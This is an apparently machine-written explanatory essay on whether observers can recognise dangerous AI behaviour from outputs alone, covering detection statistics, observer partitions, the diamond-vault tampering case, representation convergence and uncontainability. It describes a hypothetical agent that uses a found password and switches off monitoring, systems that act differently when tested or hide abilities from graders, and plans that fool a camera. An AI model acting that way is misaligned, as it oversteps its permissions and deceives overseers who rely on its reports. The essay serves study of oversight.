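# Whether people can recognise dangerous AI behaviour without understanding how the system represents the world

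## What it means to recognise danger in a system one does not understand

People who build and use AI systems judge a system mostly by its outputs, such as the text it writes, the commands it runs and the files it changes. The system's internals are a very large set of numbers that its makers can print out but mostly cannot interpret. The old question of whether outputs alone give enough warning of dangerous behaviour has become a practical one now that companies give long jobs to AI agents, programs that work through many steps with little supervision.

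Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why a nightly report takes four hours to run. An engineer opens the agent's work log and sees that at line 212 it read another team's configuration file and found a password in it. At line 213 it used the password to log in to a backup server. At line 230 it switched off a monitoring service, commenting that the service was slowing the disk. The agent is still running. Each entry could be innocent, since the backup server may hold data that the report needs, and monitoring services do slow disks. Together they also look like the early steps of a break-in. The engineer must decide whether to stop the agent, and she has only the log, part of which the agent wrote.

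The observer is the person who must judge the system's behaviour. Behaviour is dangerous if it causes serious harm or makes serious harm substantially more likely, even if the system doesn't intend it. For example, wiping the backups does the same damage whether the agent does it by mistake or on purpose.

### Numbers that nobody wrote

With an ordinary program, she could also open the source code, find the line that switches off monitoring, and read the condition a programmer wrote above it. She can't do this with an agent built on a neural network, because it has no such line.

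A neural network is a long calculation. It turns the input, say a piece of text, into a list of numbers, multiplies these by other numbers (the parameters), adds up the results, applies some simple rule such as setting the negative ones to zero, and passes the new list on to the next layer, which does the same with parameters of its own. In a language model, the last list gives a probability for every word that might come next. At the start the parameters are random and the guesses are worthless. Training then repeats one step an enormous number of times: compare the guess with the word that really followed, measure the error *L*, work out how *L* would change if a given parameter *w* rose a little, and move *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

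$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Every parameter gets this treatment at once.

Nobody decides what the network should keep track of. But a network predicts the next word in computer logs better if some pattern in its middle layers differs between passwords and file names, so training tends to produce such a difference. An internal pattern that encodes a feature of the input or of the world is called a representation.

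In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Arthur Samuel (1959) reported a program that learned to play better than its programmer in only 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave the program a list of features that seemed to matter in checkers, and the program learned their signs and relative weights. Anyone who inspected the finished program could see which feature each weight applied to. In a modern network, training determines the features as well as the weights, and the features have no names.

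This is why full access to the numbers helps so little. Suppose the engineer's company owns the network and prints every parameter. One of them, 0.0173, connects unit 4,112 in one layer to unit 87 in the next. Its contribution depends on what unit 4,112 responds to, which depends on thousands of earlier parameters, and the effect of unit 87 depends on everything after it. Someone who reads the printout is like a listener who doesn't know Finnish and learns very little from a complete recording of a Finnish conversation.

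A system is opaque to its observers when they cannot translate its representations into terms they understand. Nobody has such a translation for most of what a large network does. Researchers in interpretability, who study a model's internal workings to state what they represent and do, can sometimes name what they find. Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*, an essay for general readers, puts the parameters of many of the most powerful systems in the trillions, but it overstates the problem when it concludes that nobody can look inside them to explain a decision.

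### Recognition, prediction, explanation, anticipation

To recognise danger, the engineer must judge correctly from the available evidence that a behaviour is dangerous. She does not need to know everything about the agent to do this, so its opacity does not settle whether she can. People often confuse recognition with prediction (knowing what the system will do), explanation (knowing why it does it), or anticipation (having a kind of failure in mind before it happens), but each can occur without the others.

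Suppose the engineer reads on, and at line 260 she sees the agent sending customers' card numbers to an address outside the company. She did not expect this, she cannot say what in the network led to it, and nobody at the company had ever imagined an agent doing it, but she still correctly recognises that it is dangerous.

A colleague can confidently predict that the agent will leave a network port open tonight, because he has noticed that it does so at the end of every job. He doesn't know why it happens, and it isn't on anyone's list of faults. He thinks it is harmless, although the open port lets strangers in.

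A developer discovers that an AI agent has been deleting old logs, which no one had anticipated. He correctly traces the deletions to the agent's training, which rewarded it for freeing disk space, and closes the ticket. He has explained the behaviour without recognising the danger, because he never noticed that those logs were the only record of an earlier intrusion.

Anticipating a failure can be just as unhelpful. A year ago the security team wrote "agent uses a password nobody gave it" on its list of feared failures. When an agent does this at line 213, the reviewer on duty takes the login for routine. The list does not help him predict, explain or notice the failure.

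These cases show that people can sometimes tell when a system is dangerous even if nobody can explain it. They also show that predictability does not guarantee safety. The Scientific American essay bases trust partly on being able to predict what another party will do, but the open port is dangerous even though it is entirely predictable.

### Four conditions

If the engineer is to recognise the danger and do something about it, four things have to hold:

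1. The danger leaves a trace that she can see.
2. She looks at it.
3. She reads it correctly.
4. She does so while action still helps.

The trace can be missing because nobody recorded the act or because the system behaves differently when people are watching. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Even an attentive and highly skilled tester may miss them, because she doesn't have the evidence.

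To recognise dangerous behaviour, someone has to look at the record of it, and this step is easy to underrate. One person can read a log of a few hundred lines, but a company with 10,000 agent runs a night reads only a sample. If a dangerous run falls outside the sample, nobody sees the evidence in its log.

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, is a famous early example of people misreading a system, though a harmless one. It imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. *Computers and the Nature of Man* (Grabiner, 1986) explains that it followed a script. A word like "mother" triggered a request to hear more about the family, and when nothing in the script fitted, the program returned to an earlier topic that the user had introduced with the word "my". Users could read every word it produced and take their time, yet some decided that it could think, and there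 were proposals to use such programs to offer cheap therapy on a large scale. This shocked Weizenbaum, who had seen the same outputs but also knew how simple the program was.

Whether people have time to act depends partly on how they set the system up. The Scientific American essay distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must approve each action before the system takes it, from a human "on the loop", who can interrupt a system that acts by itself. With a human on the loop, harm can grow during the detection delay, the time between a dangerous act and the moment a responsible person recognises it.

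Since all four conditions have to hold, small shortfalls in each can add up to a large one overall. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. All four then hold about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656), so an observer fails to recognise about one danger in three. To recognise 90% of dangers, the observer would need each condition to hold about 97.4% of the time.

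Independence is a strong assumption, and real failures probably cluster. If the same tired reviewer skips, misreads and responds too slowly to the same few cases, so that all the failures coincide, the total rises to 90%. It drops to 60% if no two failures fall on the same case. The total can never exceed its weakest part. If half of all dangerous acts leave nothing to see, better reviewers cannot raise it above 50%.

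Of the four, only correct reading depends directly on understanding the system's representations, and it does not always. The engineer can know that card numbers should not leave the company without knowing anything about networks, because that is a fact about the company. The password at line 212 is harder to read correctly, because an agent could produce that line either to make the report run faster or to get into the backup server, and the difference lies inside the agent. Reading is harder still under concept mismatch, where the system draws distinctions that its observer does not, or the reverse.

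Whether anyone looks depends on staffing and habit. Whether there is time depends on how fast the system works and which of its actions someone can undo. Whether there is a visible trace usually depends on good logging. The exception is a danger that so far exists only within the network, as in a system that behaves well until it meets a particular signal. Until the signal comes, the only trace is in the parameters, so an observer who cannot interpret them cannot see it.

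### What "reliably" could mean

Correctly stopping one dangerous agent is weak evidence that an observer can recognise danger, because she might stop every agent she sees. Judging her requires three numbers, measured over many cases. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases that she flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that she flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous, which does not depend on the observer.

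Say that 10 of the 10,000 nightly runs are dangerous, a base rate of 0.1%, and that the engineer has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. She flags 9 of the 10 dangerous runs and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 in 100 of her alarms are real. In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}$$

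and when *b* is tiny, *f* dominates. Cutting her false alarms from 5% to 0.1% would make nearly half her alarms real. Plain accuracy hides all of this: a reviewer who never flags anything is right about 99.9% of these runs. The 66% worked out above is itself a hit rate, provided that a flag raised too late counts as a miss.

How good these numbers have to be depends on the harm. Suppose the agent occasionally overwrites a file that has a backup. Each miss takes somebody an hour to fix, and after a few misses the team knows the pattern and adds a check. For ordinary harms like this, "reliably" can mean that misses and false alarms together waste less than the agent saves, and a 90% hit rate may be enough.

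When harm is irreversible, observers cannot afterwards make up for a first miss by learning from it, so the relevant measure is the probability of catching every case. If misses are independent, an observer with hit rate *h* catches all of *n* dangerous cases with probability *hⁿ*. This is about 35% for ten cases at a 90% hit rate, and about 37% for a hundred cases at 99%. Keeping the chance of any miss in a hundred cases below 1% requires a hit rate of roughly 99.99%, which is hard to demonstrate. If an observer catches all of *n* test cases, the result supports, at the usual 95% confidence, only the claim that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the miss rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 staged dangers, all caught and all resembling real ones.

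The engineer can avoid part of this problem by stopping the agent before she is sure it is dangerous. If a stop loses *c* hours of work and the harm it would prevent amounts to *L* hours, stopping is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds *c*/*L*. If *c* is 1 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and the probability of danger given lines 212 to 230 is surely higher. But she would be acting as a precaution, without having recognised danger. A threshold that low also produces many false alarms, and reviewers who repeatedly find nothing stop looking properly. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed.

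### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The worry that people may recognise danger too late is much older than today's AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. Having an off switch within reach does not solve this problem, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot sense his body's position.

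Wiener's plainest example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The owner understands the factory well enough to predict what it will do tomorrow and explain why, but he still recognises the danger too late. Understanding how a machine works is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for recognising that it is dangerous.

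Samuel answered in *Science* that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he held that a machine has no will, that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Wiener had rejected almost the same formula at the start of his article. Samuel's reply has some force against the fear, which Wiener did raise, that machines will come to dominate their makers. It does not answer the point about time, because the bottle factory can ruin its owner without having a will. Supplying the rules also does not guarantee that a programmer can foresee what they will produce, since Samuel's own program had outplayed him.

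Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, his draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, and pointed to the good that computers had done. That was a fair judgement of two decades of machines that, by his own account, people had used chiefly to store and process information, but it is weak evidence about systems that learn their own features. Samuel had chosen the features for his checkers program himself, so everything it learned was in terms he had set. Nobody chose the features in the network behind the engineer's agent, so she cannot assume that they match hers.

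## Whether an AI system's concepts differ from ours, and what that can hide

An engineer and her AI agent can each have concepts the other lacks. If she distinguishes servers the agent is allowed to enter from those it is merely able to enter, and the agent does not, it will eventually enter one it shouldn't, and she has a chance of seeing that. If the agent draws a distinction that she lacks, two situations that differ for the agent look the same to her, and she will see nothing to warn her if one of them is dangerous.

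### Situations an observer cannot tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes this exact by describing any observer, human or machine, through the situations it cannot tell apart. Let Σ be the set of all situations that observer *A* might face. A perception map *P_A* assigns to each situation *s* whatever *A* registers of it, the percept *P_A*(*s*). Two situations are equivalent for *A* when their percepts are equal:

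$$s \equiv_A s' \iff P_A(s) = P_A(s')$$

Every situation then belongs to exactly one class of situations that *A* cannot tell apart, and these classes form *A*'s partition. For an electrician who can't distinguish red from green, a red wire and an otherwise identical green one belong to the same class. One observer is at least as sharp as another if each of its classes fits inside a single class of the other. Often neither is sharper, because each can distinguish some pair of situations that the other can't. On this account, a concept mismatch is a difference between the system's partition and the observer's.

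The theory rests on one axiom: whatever an observer does in response to a situation depends on the situation only through the percept. A lemma follows. Suppose *A* computes a verdict *f* from its percepts by some rule *g*, so that *f*(*s*) = *g*(*P_A*(*s*)). Then *f* cannot vary within a class. The proof takes one line, because a rule gives the same output whenever it gets the same input:

$$s \equiv_A s' \;\Rightarrow\; f(s) = g(P_A(s)) = g(P_A(s')) = f(s')$$

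However careful, experienced or well paid the electrician is, he will judge both wires the same. The lemma also applies to what he says about himself. If he looks at the wires one at a time, he can't tell from what he sees that he is missing a difference. He can find out only from someone or something that can tell the wires apart.

### A floor, never a ceiling

Suppose *A* now tests a system *B*. If *B* draws every distinction that *A* draws, and some others, it can work out which of *A*'s classes a situation belongs to and give a reply that suits the whole class. Its replies then don't reveal the extra distinctions. But if *B* fails to distinguish two situations that *A* distinguishes, and no reply is right for both, then by the lemma *B* gives the same reply to both and gets at least one wrong. Tests of behaviour can therefore show that a system draws certain distinctions, but not that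 it draws no others.

Mahran illustrates this with twenty solutions to a problem. Each ends in a digit from 0 to 9 and uses either valid or flawed reasoning. A judge who looks only at the final digit sorts them into ten classes, each with one valid and one flawed solution. The judge gives a system one solution at a time and accepts any solution it returns with the same final digit.

- One system reads both the reasoning and the digit. It always returns a valid solution with the right digit, and passes all twenty times.
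- Another reads only the digit. It returns exactly the same solutions, so the judge cannot know which of the two can follow the reasoning.
- A system that mistakes every 8 for a 3 gives the same reply to both digits and fails on one of them.

A judge who took failure as a sign of hidden ability would suspect the system with bad eyesight and clear the one that hides the fact that it reads the reasoning. If a second judge who looks only at the reasoning joins the first, together they can separate all twenty solutions, and a system that reads the reasoning can now show that it does, if it cooperates. But if it keeps returning valid solutions regardless, it fails on the flawed ones exactly as the digit reader does, so the two judges still can't tell whether a system is unwilling or unable.

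Mahran acknowledges that tests were already widely understood to set only a lower bound on ability. Evaluators usually attribute this to testers not pushing the system hard enough. The partition account adds that the person grading the answers may be unable to see the difference that matters, in which case harder questions don't help.

How far this applies to real systems depends on several strong assumptions. The classes have sharp edges, while real perception is graded and noisy, and the system carries no memory from one test to the next. The argument that a missing distinction must show up also requires the tester to try both situations of a confused pair, which nobody can guarantee in practice. Even then, a system that answers at random can pass with probability at most 1/4 per confused pair, or 1/4^*m* if the tester repeats each question *m* times. The concealment result assumes that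 every question has some acceptable reply and that the system knows how its tester perceives things. The theorem proves that a suitable rule for replying exists, but not that any real system can compute the rule or would use it.

A further limitation applies particularly to language models. Any route from input to output counts as perception, including word-for-word copying. A chatbot that can repeat the questions "is 91 prime?" and "is 97 prime?" therefore separates them, even if it cannot detect that the answers differ. The floor for such a system is high, but it indicates almost nothing about competence. The work is also a single-author preprint. Its central proofs are short enough to check by hand, so the fit of the model is more in doubt than the mathematics.

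### The diamond and the camera

This kind of blindness does the most damage in a thought experiment from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The report imagines a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts that no person knows how to coordinate, so an AI system operates them. One component, the predictor, takes a plan (a sequence of actions) and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries it out. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search goes through many plans and picks the one that the model rates highest.

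Some of the plans are simple enough to follow, but others are far too complicated. A few of the complicated ones replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture still shows a diamond on its pedestal after the real one is gone.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense register the tampering, because otherwise it could not have correctly predicted what the camera would show after a long, complicated series of actions. The predictor would then have latent knowledge, meaning information that a model uses internally but does not report. The argument requires a predictor that is accurate in general. A crude predictor that always predicted an untouched diamond would also be right about the tampered videos, but it would contain no information about tampering.

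The partition definition fits this case exactly if the raters see only the video. A safe plan and a tampered plan with the same video then fall into one class, and the raters can't tell them apart, however closely they look. But in the original story the raters also see the list of actions. They can tell that two long lists differ, just as someone who reads no Chinese can tell two Chinese sentences apart. Strictly speaking, then, the plans fall into different classes and the lemma sets no limit, even though the raters don't know which difference matters.

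The definition is therefore too narrow to cover everything people mean by a difference in concepts. We can keep the lemma by applying it to what the raters' verdict actually depends on. If raters go by the picture whenever they can't follow a plan, they will give the same verdict on all such plans with the same picture, whatever other information they have. This limit comes from a lack of skill, so training or better tools might move it. Someone may also be able to check what a plan leads to without following each step. But a rater who has only the camera's pictures cannot learn to see a difference that the camera didn't record.

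### One thousand plans

Suppose the search has 1,000 plans to choose from.

| Number of plans | What happens to the diamond | What the camera shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | It stays safe | A diamond |
| 90 | It is gone | An empty pedestal |
| 10 | It is gone | A diamond |

A rater who rejects every plan that ends with an empty pedestal catches 90 of the 100 bad plans and never rejects a good one. That leaves 910 plans that look safe, including 10 bad ones. If the vault picked at random among those 910, it would lose the diamond about 1.1% of the time.

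The search picks the plan with the highest rating, not a random one. Suppose the ten tampered plans look slightly better than the rest because they feed the camera an old recording in which the light is perfect. They are rated 0.99, and no untampered plan is rated above 0.98, so the search picks a tampered plan every time. The rater's 90% accuracy still holds across all the plans, but the only plan anyone carries out is one she would have misjudged.

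The danger grows with the number of plans searched. If the search looks at 10 plans drawn at random from the thousand, there is about a 9.6% chance that they include at least one tampered plan, which then wins. With 100 plans the chance is about 65%, and with all 1,000 a tampered plan is certain to win.

This result depends on the tampered videos looking slightly better than the safe ones. If both got exactly the same rating and the vault broke ties at random, the risk would stay at 1.1%. If the tampered videos looked slightly worse, a full search would never choose one. Searching therefore magnifies any link between tampering and looking good, and adds no risk without one. There is some reason to expect tampered videos to look better, at least among plans that control the camera well, because those plans can show whichever picture people rate highest, while a plan that really guards the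 diamond has to show the room as it is.

Adding sensors makes a random choice of plan safer but may not stop a full search from finding a tampered one. Suppose a scale under the pedestal exposes nine of the ten tampered plans. A random choice among the plans that still look safe now goes wrong once in 901 times, or about 0.11%, a roughly tenfold improvement. The full search still finds the one plan that fools both the camera and the scale. Mahran proves more generally that an added monitor improves the observers' combined information only if it distinguishes two situations that look the same on all the existing monitors, so a second camera beside the first may add nothing. Christiano and colleagues think that independent sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat any given set, and because something has already gone wrong if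 the owner needs ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

### Two ways to answer a question

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favours asking the system, through a reporter attached to the predictor. The reporter would use the predictor's internal calculation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Trainers would teach it on simple cases where people are sure of the truth, and hope that it still answers truthfully in complicated ones.

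Two quite different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor may record what is at each point in space. The translator searches those points for the diamond and gives the human answer that fits its location. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that answer. If the diamond has gone but the camera still shows it, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, and the simulator answers "yes".

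Write *y*(*x*) for the label that people give to a training case *x*. Training adjusts a reporter *r* to make its total error small:

$$\text{total error}(r) = \sum_{x} \text{error}\big(r(x),\, y(x)\big)$$

People label the simple cases correctly, so the translator and the simulator both match the label on every *x*. The two reporters therefore have the same total error, and the data can't be used to choose between them.

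Adding harder cases makes things worse if people label them by looking. The labels are human judgements, so by the lemma they cannot vary within a human class. If people label all 1,000 plans from the picture alone, they will mark the ten tampered plans as safe. Measured against those labels, the simulator makes no errors and the translator makes ten, so training penalises the translator for correct answers. Christiano and colleagues observe more generally that any human mistake in the labels favours the simulator.

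Trainers could stage the theft themselves, so they would know what happened without trusting the camera. They could then tell the translator from a simulator of someone who has only the video. This works for tampering that people can think of and stage, but the worrying plans are those nobody would have thought of.

Christiano and colleagues show that a reporter could answer well on every question people can check and still give false answers on the rest. They do not prove that real training produces human simulators. They look for a single conceivable case in which a training method fails, and they admit that it is not obvious which reporter training would find. They also treat both the predictor and the person as tidy networks of variables linked by probabilities, which no real model is. They reply, reasonably, that it would be odd for a method to work on messy systems and fail on tidy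 ones.

*ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning a mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's. This should be easier if the two models are already much alike.

### How alien the contents are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues strongly that an advanced AI system's concepts would differ from ours. Point 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, describes such a system as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He claims that people cannot read the numbers inside a model such as GPT-3 and, separately, that even if they could, what they found would very likely not translate into human thought. The second claim is much more serious for the vault, because if nothing in the predictor corresponds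 to "the diamond is on the pedestal", training cannot find a direct translator.

Yudkowsky gives no measurements to support point 33, and he has since taken a milder view. He came to expect AI systems to have some recognisable concepts for plain facts about nature, such as electrons. He expected larger differences in concepts that depend more on what the system can do, and the largest in those that depend on how it works inside. "Easy to understand" is one of the last kind, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. On this view, a translator might correctly report where the diamond is, but do much worse at reporting whether the diamond's owner could understand a plan. The view is plausible, but it is still a prediction rather than a finding.

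Image classifiers provide better evidence that an AI system's concepts can differ from ours. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a trained network's answer, for instance from dog to cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's new answer and trained a second network on only these photographs. The labels looked wrong to people, but the second network still learned to classify unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help identify cats in real photographs, and that networks can use but people can't see.

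This is a concept mismatch in the strict sense, because the network puts two pictures that people would class together into different classes. But the result is for classifiers from 2019, which learned only from labelled pictures. Researchers actively dispute whether systems that learn from far more varied data end up with concepts closer to ours.

### Whether models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different AI models come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow larger and more general. They argue that images and text are projections of the same world, and that each new task a model must master rules out some ways of representing it, leaving few that work for every task. If the world itself determines which representations remain, human concepts might be similar to them.

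To measure agreement, they took Wikipedia pictures with their captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For every item *i* one can then find the *k* nearest neighbours among the pictures and the *k* nearest among the captions, and see how many coincide:

$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{picture}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{caption}}(i)|}{k}$$

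The final score is the average over all items. With 1,024 items and *k* = 10, chance would give about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, and among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks resembled each other more. But the best score between language and vision models was 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

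They also prove that certain learners must arrive at the same pattern of similarities if each kind of data preserves all the information about the world. Real data don't meet this condition. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends the proof to another family of training methods. It shows that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, but this result also depends heavily on a condition, which is that the models' data depict one world and pair up the same states of it.

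Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that deeper and wider networks can score as more alike because of their size alone. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which inputs were near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that, by one common measure, untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Much of the likeness between language models therefore seems to come from their shared design, which would make it poor evidence about the world they learned from.

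In the most damaging test, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million while keeping *k*, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at 10. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour is often just another car, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model matches it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When *k* grew in step with the collection, agreement held steady. The two models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

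*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, since each item's *k* nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. That is correct, and Koepke and colleagues say much the same about their own measure. But scale can't fully explain the collapse, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 when the collection was enlarged in the same way.

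Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer follow the rising trend when ability is measured by reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, still found part of the trend. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a general knowledge test and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66, against 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Mathematical ability was not significantly correlated with agreement. Even in the best conditions, agreement between language and vision models was only slightly above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

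*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives evidence for convergence that does not depend on counting neighbours. It examines the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce a given word. Across vision and language models, these directions match approximately after a rotation. Adding a rotated direction from a text-only model to a vision-language model's representation of part of an image changed which object the vision-language model named in that part, but not elsewhere. So at least some of the common structure affects what both models produce.

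The scores compare models with other models, and only a little of the evidence concerns people. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found similarities between neural networks and brains. They also reproduced a finding that language models trained only on text represent colours as about as similar to each other as people perceive them to be. This evidence makes it likely that a capable model has something like our concept of a diamond, and Yudkowsky's "utterly alien" seems too strong for everyday objects.

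Danger often depends on fine distinctions, such as the one between a diamond and a good copy. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains why similarity scores can't settle such cases. A pattern that responds to diamonds may represent "diamond", or it may represent "diamond or convincing fake", and both readings give the same score if the test pictures contain no fakes. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

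### Concepts that people can learn

A mismatch between an AI system's concepts and ours need not be permanent. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to copy, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had concepts that people lack and whether people could learn them.

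The researchers first searched AlphaZero's internals for directions that correspond to a plan, meaning a series of moves with a purpose. They kept those that contained information absent from a comparable analysis of human games and that another AI program could learn to use. For each remaining concept, they collected chess positions that illustrate it and gave them as puzzles to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose. In one position, most players would capture on the h-file with the rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board.

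This counts against the idea that if a machine knows something people don't, it must be beyond human grasp. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that break with traditional principles, which makes them much less foreign than what Yudkowsky described. But the study's design favoured concepts that people could learn. The researchers discarded concepts that another program couldn't learn, looked only for concepts represented as a single direction inside the network, and taught them to four of the best players in the world. The study would have missed any concept that failed one of these conditions, so we can't use it to estimate how many such concepts there are.

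Experts had already studied AlphaZero's games by hand and found patterns, such as how often it pushes pawns at the edge of the board. Schut and colleagues regard this as looking at the machine through human concepts, which tends to turn up what people already have words for. To find the concepts the grandmasters learned, they needed access to the network's internals and a subject in which it is comparatively easy to establish who is right. But the owner of the vault would have to teach her raters to tell a tampered plan from a safe one without knowing, for the plans that matter most, which is which.

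## Whether an output can be checked by someone who could not have produced it

The owner of the vault needs raters who can judge plans they could never have written. People do this every day, as when a diner who can't cook notices that the fish has gone bad, or a passenger who can't fly notices that the plane has landed in the wrong city. If judging an AI system's plans is like this, the raters don't need to know everything the system knows. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the comparison fails once a system is capable enough.

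### The argument

His argument runs through points 28 to 31 and point 36 of the list. Written out as premises, it goes:

1. A system more capable than its observers considers options that they do not.
2. Its outputs take effect through a world that the observers know only in part.
3. A plan that achieves what people cannot yet achieve relies on facts that they lack.
4. A system that is aware of its situation can choose outputs that mislead its observers, even about how capable and how aware it is.
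5. So observers cannot establish, by inspecting the system's outputs, that the outputs are safe.

Yudkowsky is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any kind of intellectual work, and mainly about using it for one enormous job, which is to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. Early in the list he writes that he would accept a system that does such a job with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't demanding certainty. Since inspecting anything, even a bridge, leaves some doubt, the conclusion has to mean that inspection hardly improves the odds.

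### The air conditioner and the chess computer

The terms for this problem come from *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI safety and other topics. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for an observer when it may use strategies that she can't think of in advance. It is *strongly* uncontainable when it can use facts she doesn't know to form strategies that she wouldn't recognise as successful even if she saw them beforehand.

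A 10th-century builder who wants a cooler house can think of building on a hill or leading a stream through the living room. If he were given an exact drawing of an air conditioner, he could see every pipe but couldn't tell that cold air would come out, because he doesn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a pump. Yudkowsky uses the same example in point 36 and adds that we understand the human mind about as badly as the builder understands the air conditioner, citing optical illusions and hypnosis as evidence. A plan that works by influencing people might therefore look harmless to those people.

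How well an observer can contain a machine depends on the domain. A domain is rich, relative to her, if it has too many strategies for her to search and no known law that would let her rule outcomes out. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, and even a perfect machine can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But the rules of the game limit only the moves on the board, and the machine itself sits in the real world, which is very rich. Arbital gives the far-fetched example of a machine that makes its transistors work as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

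Whether people can check a system's output is a separate question from whether they can predict it. Nobody could reliably predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because anyone who could would have played at least as well by making the predicted moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents this argument as a short proof by contradiction. If a person could predict every decision of a system smarter than all people, she could make the same decisions and would then be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption. The proof has a gap, since someone might predict a program by running a copy of it, which wouldn't make them any smarter. Even if the proof held, it would only rule out predicting every decision. A spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still be confident that it will beat an ordinary player,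 and Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict the outcome without predicting the steps.

Unpredictable moves also tend to make sense afterwards. The spectator would never have found the move, but a few turns later she can see that it won the queen. A strongly uncontainable plan remains obscure even when she can inspect all of it, so only the strong form supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. The spectator who bets on Deep Blue also knows that its goal is to win at chess. Predicting that a system will achieve its goal is reassuring only to someone who knows the goal and doesn't mind it.

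The definition of strong uncontainability also has a large loophole, because it covers only what the builder can tell from the output alone. He fails because he has only the drawing. If he could run the machine for a minute, he would know what it does. A patient teacher could also show him that air warms when you squeeze it and cools when you let it expand, and he could test each fact on the spot. However, a trial run is only an option if he can undo the results, and an explanation helps only if it is honest.

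### Options nobody thought of

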